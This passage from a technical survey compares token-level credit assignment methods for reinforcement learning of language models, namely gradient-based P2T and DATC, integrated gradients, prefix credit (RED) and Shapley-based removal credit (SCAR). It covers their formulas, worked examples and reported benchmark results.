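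P2T ignores the sign of $I_i$, so in a good step, a token that lowers the score gets extra reward just like one that raises it. Using the sign reduced accuracy to 52.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest the positive and negative adjustments do not balance within a step.

The choice of placeholder mattered about as much as the method. The reward model's padding token gave 53.8%, the average of all its embeddings 52.5%, and a vector of zeros 51.4%. The marker that ends a response gave 50.3%, no better than leaving the step's score undivided. Wu and colleagues explain that this marker signals a complete response, so inserting it adds information instead of removing it.

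Because P2T depends on a placeholder, it can also give frequent tokens too much credit. When a policy writes "the", the likely alternative is "a", not padding. Padding in the middle of a sentence might change the score considerably even if "a" would have left it unchanged. P2T would then give "the" a large share of the credit, although choosing it over "a" made no difference to the score.

### Integrated gradients

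The slope at a token's actual embedding can also poorly predict the effect of replacing the token. Suppose we move gradually from the placeholder embedding to the token's actual embedding, and the score after a fraction $s$ of the way is $2s-s^2$. The score rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at the end is zero, so P2T's formula would give the token no credit.

*Integrated gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017, avoids this by averaging the slope along the whole path:

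$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(e_i-e_\varnothing)^\top\int_0^1\nabla_{e_i}R\big(E_\varnothing+s(E-E_\varnothing)\big)\,ds,$$

where $E_\varnothing$ is the response with a placeholder at every position. In the example the slope is $2-2s$, which averages to 1, the correct credit. The credits of all the tokens add up exactly to $R(E)-R(E_\varnothing)$, whereas P2T's estimates need not add up to anything in particular.

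Software approximates the integral with a few dozen to a few hundred points, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Repeating this for every training response takes a lot of computation, whereas P2T uses only one gradient. The points along the path are also blends of real and placeholder embeddings, which the reward model never saw in training. P2T's results with artificial placeholders suggest that such inputs make the estimates worse.

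### Comparing a token with its alternatives

A method from October 2026 drops the placeholder and uses the tokens that the policy might have written instead. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, call it DATC. It starts with the same gradient as P2T, $\nabla_{e_t}R$, and estimates the effect of every token $b$ in the vocabulary from that token's embedding $W_b$:

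$$v_t(b)=\langle\nabla_{e_t}R,\,W_b\rangle,\qquad C_t(b)=v_t(b)-\sum_c p_t(c)\,v_t(c).$$

The second formula subtracts the average over the policy's own probabilities $p_t$. The result is an advantage, assuming the reward model's score is a linear function of the embedding.

The next step accounts for what a GRPO update does. Making the written token $a$ more likely also makes every other token less likely, in proportion to its probability. The predicted effect on the score is

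$$d_t=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[p_t(a)\,C_t(a)-\sum_b p_t(b)^2\,C_t(b)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalize rewards. Finally, DATC turns these values into weights that average 1 over the response's $T$ tokens, and multiplies the advantage $A$ by them:

$$w_t=T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A\,d_t/\tau).$$

The tokens with the highest $d_t$ get the most reward in a good response, and those with the lowest $d_t$ get the most blame in a bad one. DATC first puts the $d_t$ of each response on a common scale, then raises $\tau$ until every weight lies between 0.25 and 4.

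The formula treats many frequent tokens sensibly. Suppose the policy has only two candidates, the written token has probability $p$, and its estimated effect exceeds the other's by $\Delta$. With $\sigma=1$, the formula reduces to

$$d_t=2p(1-p)^2\Delta.$$

If $p=0.5$, this is $0.25\,\Delta$. If $p=0.99$, it is $0.0002\,\Delta$, so a near-certain word gets almost no credit however steep the reward model's gradient is. A common word with equally good alternatives gets no credit, because $\Delta$ is zero. The linear estimate may still show a difference between "So" and "Therefore" where the reward model would score the two responses alike.

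A token with zero credit ($d_t=0$) may still receive nearly the usual GRPO update, because the softmax compares $d_t$ across the response. DATC also leaves line breaks, other whitespace and the end marker at a weight of exactly 1.

Hu and colleagues trained two models on general instructions, each from two starting points. These are the win rates in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs for DATC:

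| Starting model | AlpacaEval: GRPO | AlpacaEval: DATC | Arena-Hard: GRPO | Arena-Hard: DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4 | 49.6 ± 1.1 | 28.5 | 39.3 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 73.7 ± 1.6 | 73.6 | 74.9 ± 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 ± 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 | 27.1 ± 1.3 | 8.4 | 9.4 ± 0.6 |

The gains on the instruction-tuned Qwen model are smaller than the variation between runs, but those on the Qwen base model are large. They don't seem to come from longer answers, because DATC's responses were shorter than GRPO's by the end of training from both base models. DATC used 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time than GRPO. It also requires the policy and the reward model to divide text into the same tokens, which rules out many pairs of models.

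### Prefix credit

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, need neither gradients nor placeholders. The layer that turns the last token's representation into the reward model's score also works at every earlier position. One forward pass therefore gives a score for each prefix, meaning the response up to some point. The token's credit is the difference between neighboring scores:

$$r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{<t}).$$

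If the reward model's score is 0.2 after "The answer is" and 0.9 after "The answer is 4", then "4" gets a credit of +0.7. Over the whole response, the credits add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The reward model has to process the response anyway, so calculating the credits takes almost no extra computation.

Reward models learn from finished responses, so they aren't trained to score half a sentence. Suppose the score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 at a full stop, because the text now looks complete, then falls back to 0.5 when the next sentence opens with "The". The full stop gets a credit of +0.3 and "The" gets −0.3, although neither changed how good the finished response would be.

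How much harm this does depends on the algorithm. If the algorithm adds up all the rewards from a token onward, the sum is

$$R(x,y)-R(x,y_{<t}).$$

Every token then gets the final score minus a number that depends only on the text before it. Subtracting such a number doesn't bias the update, so errors in scoring prefixes only add noise. RED's claim to leave the best policy unchanged is sound for the same reason, since its potential depends only on the text so far, unlike the potential in Attention Based Credit (ABC). But if an algorithm uses each $r_t$ as the weight of its own token, the full stop still gets +0.3.

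Li and colleagues used PPO with a setting that shrinks rewards by 5% for each token of delay. Ignoring the value network, these two changes would give the full stop a credit of $0.3-0.95\times0.3=0.015$. The setting also explains why RED can speed up learning. A reward 100 tokens later shrinks to 0.6% of its size, so with a single score at the end, the credit for early tokens depends almost entirely on the value network.

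These are their results for question answering. The last two columns give the percentage of responses that GPT-4 preferred to those of the starting model, minus the percentage it judged worse:

| Base model | Reward: PPO | Reward: ABC | Reward: RED | Net wins: PPO | Net wins: RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
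| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | – | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

RED raised the reward on all three models, but GPT-4 rated the answers clearly better only for the oldest. On the other two, RED both won and lost more comparisons than PPO. RED evidently makes the policy better at earning a high score from the reward model, but a higher score does not always mean better answers.

Two further tests provide little evidence about whether the credit falls on the right tokens. Twenty annotators judged 97% of the token rewards reasonable, but they considered only the most important words and did not compare RED with another signal. Li and colleagues also added random noise as large as the token rewards' own variation, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still outperformed ordinary PPO, so its advantage doesn't depend on precise credit.

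Their appendix relates prefix credit to the log-ratio:

$$R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\frac{\tilde\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\beta\log Z_t.$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the policy obtained by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the prefix credit, and $Z_t$ makes its probabilities sum to one. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO implicitly divides credit in the same way, but they drop the last term as if it depended only on the prompt. The term depends on all the tokens so far, so it generally does not cancel between two responses. It is zero if the prefix score equals $V^*$, the optimal value in the first derivation of the log-ratio, and the two kinds of credit are then the same. But training a reward model only on finished responses does not enforce this condition.

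### Removal credit

Removing a single token can give a misleading answer when its effect depends on other tokens. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, deal with this by using *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game fairly among its players. In SCAR the players are pieces of the response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. For any subset $S$ of the $N$ pieces, $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when blanks replace all the other pieces. The credit of piece $i$ is

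$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

We would get this credit for piece $i$ by adding the pieces in every possible order and averaging how much the score changes when we add piece $i$. The credits add up to the full response's score, and a piece that never changes the score gets zero.

Exact calculation takes $2^N$ evaluations, or more than a million for 20 tokens. SCAR instead uses an approximation called Owen values. It arranges the pieces in nested groups and varies the members of only one group at a time, with every other group either wholly present or wholly absent. The number of evaluations then grows with the square of $N$. Even so, 1,000 training steps on summaries of about 50 tokens took 48 GPU-hours when the pieces were tokens. When the pieces were grammatical phrases, training took 7 GPU-hours and gave similar rewards, though each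 version was run only once.

Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with a single reward at the end and with a reward spread evenly over the tokens. These are the average rewards on test prompts:

| Task and policy | Reward at the end | Reward spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions, OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

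An automatic judge preferred SCAR's summaries to those from attention-based credit (ABC) 60.3% of the time, and its answers to instructions 54.9% of the time. Against ordinary training with one reward at the end, the judge preferred SCAR's summaries 61.2% of the time and its answers 56.3% of the time. On summaries, the phrase-level version of SCAR also reached a higher reward than ABC for the same GPU time, but the token-level version fell behind ABC.

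SCAR's claim that it leaves the best policy unchanged has the same flaw as ABC's, because an earlier phrase's share of the reward depends on the words that come later.

Removal can also give common words too much credit. Most of the subsets are broken sentences with half their words missing, which the reward model was not trained to score, so a function word can get credit just for holding a sentence together. In one of SCAR's published examples, a film review ends with "powerful and moving story". The method sensibly gives "moving" +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, but it also gives "and" +0.5 and the final full stop +0.8, slightly more than "story". Using whole phrases as pieces reduces this problem because "and" stays with its neighbors, but the words within a phrase no longer get separate scores.

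The method also needs a scorer that can handle text with gaps. Cao and colleagues note that this excludes verifiers that check only the final answer to a math problem.

### When two tokens matter only together

Prefix and removal credit can divide the same score very differently. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Mauritius?" and the response is "It's Port Louis", which we treat as three tokens. The reward model gives 1 to any version that contains both "Port" and "Louis" and 0 to everything else.

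The prefix scores are 0 for the prompt, 0 after "It's", 0 after "Port" and 1 after "Louis", so prefix credit gives the whole reward to "Louis". For Shapley values, "Port" adds 1 in the half of the possible orders where it comes after "Louis" and nothing in the other half, so its credit is 0.5. By the same reasoning, "Louis" also gets 0.5.

Neither calculation considers what the policy would have written. Suppose that after "It's", it writes "Port" half the time and some wrong city otherwise, and that after "Port" it writes "Louis" 99% of the time. The chance of a correct answer is 0.495 until "Port" appears, then 0.99, then 1. The last two columns follow from these numbers:

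| Token | Prefix | Shapley | Advantage | Exact log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Port" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.69 |
| "Louis" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The policy made its real choice at "Port", but prefix credit rewards the word that was almost certain to follow, and Shapley values split the reward equally. Prefix credit would be right if the reward model predicted the final score from each prefix, because its scores would then track the policy's chance of success. Shapley values would still split the reward, because they depend only on the finished text.

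Suppose instead that the reward model gives "Port Louis" only 0.7 without the common word "It's", because it isn't a full sentence. "It's" now adds 0.3 in the one-third of orders where it comes last, so it gets a credit of 0.1. "Port" and "Louis" get 0.45 each. Prefix credit doesn't change, and "It's" still gets zero.

Prefix credit can also give no credit to a common word that matters. For example, a reward model might give 0 to "not", −2 to "bad" and +1 to the full review "not bad". Prefix credit then gives 0 to "not" and +1 to "bad". The Shapley values are +1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad", which match how the phrase works much better.

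### Direct comparisons

Only Wu and colleagues directly tested the log-ratio against one of these three kinds of credit. They compared P2T with two log-ratio methods: PRIME, which uses a separate scorer, and SPRO, which uses the ratio of the policy itself to its reference model. All three methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained on the same math and coding problems. The average scores on six benchmarks were 33.5% for GRPO, 36.0% for PRIME, 38.4% for SPRO and 40.7% for P2T.

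The gradient method did better here, but it used more information. P2T used an existing process reward model, trained to judge the correctness of reasoning steps, whereas PRIME learned only from outcomes. On the math benchmarks above, adding that model's step scores to GRPO without dividing them among tokens improved results by 2.6 points. P2T's lead over SPRO is 2.3 points, so it could come entirely from the extra information. A fair test would combine the same step scores with weights from a log-ratio.

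Hu and colleagues compared gradient and prefix credit on Qwen3-14B-Base, along with two altered versions of DATC. In the last column, seven people chose the best of four anonymous responses to each of 120 prompts:

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Best response, by human vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| P2T | 36.4% | 29.7% | 15.0% |
| RED | 13.2% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| DATC | 49.6% | 39.3% | 65.0% |
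| DATC, shuffled weights | 32.6% | 27.0% | – |
| DATC, gradient sizes only | 1.5% | 1.2% | – |

P2T did no better than GRPO and RED did much worse, which contradicts their developers' results. The setting did not favor either method, since P2T was designed for scores on reasoning steps and RED's main experiments used PPO, whose value network can compensate for errors in the prefix scores. The human vote is better evidence than most of these papers have, though the winning method's developers organized it.

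The shuffled weights did worse than GRPO, so DATC's gain depends on which tokens get the credit. The collapse in the last row is harder to interpret. That version uses only the sizes of the reward gradient and the GRPO update, and ignores whether they point the same way. It favors tokens with large gradients in a good response, but the formula reverses the order in a bad one, so the heaviest penalties fall on tokens with the smallest gradients. These are mostly routine words the model was nearly certain of. Penalizing them could ruin a model by itself, so the collapse doesn't prove that gradient sizes are useless. P2T also ignores the sign, and it did not collapse.

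None of the studies covered here trains the same model with log-ratio credit and with attention, prefix or removal credit. The evidence linking those methods is indirect. RED and SCAR each beat ABC in their developers' experiments, but ABC did worse than plain PPO in RED's question-answering tests and better than it in ABC's own. The last column of the table marks the missing comparisons:

| Credit | What it measures | Sign | Cost for $N$ tokens | Needs a reward model? | Typical error with frequent tokens | Tested directly against the log-ratio? |
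|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Change in a token's log-probability between two models or prompts | Positive or negative | One or two forward passes, plus training for a separate scorer | No | Rewards "So" or "The" after a change of style | – |
| Attention | How much a model draws on a token | None of its own | At most one extra forward pass | ABC does; FlowTracer does not | Large weights on full stops and first tokens | No |
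| Gradient | Estimated change in score if the token changed | Positive or negative, but P2T ignores it | One forward and one backward pass; dozens or more for integrated gradients | Yes, with access to its gradients | P2T credits words that have no meaningful alternative | Yes: P2T beat PRIME and SPRO, with extra information |
| Prefix | Change in score when the token is added | Positive or negative | No extra passes | Yes, one that can score unfinished text | Jumps at full stops and sentence openings; misses "not" in "not bad" | No |
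| Removal | Average change in score when the piece joins a subset of the others | Positive or negative | About $N^2$ evaluations with Owen values; $2^N$ exactly | Yes, one that can score text with gaps | Credits function words for keeping text grammatical | No |
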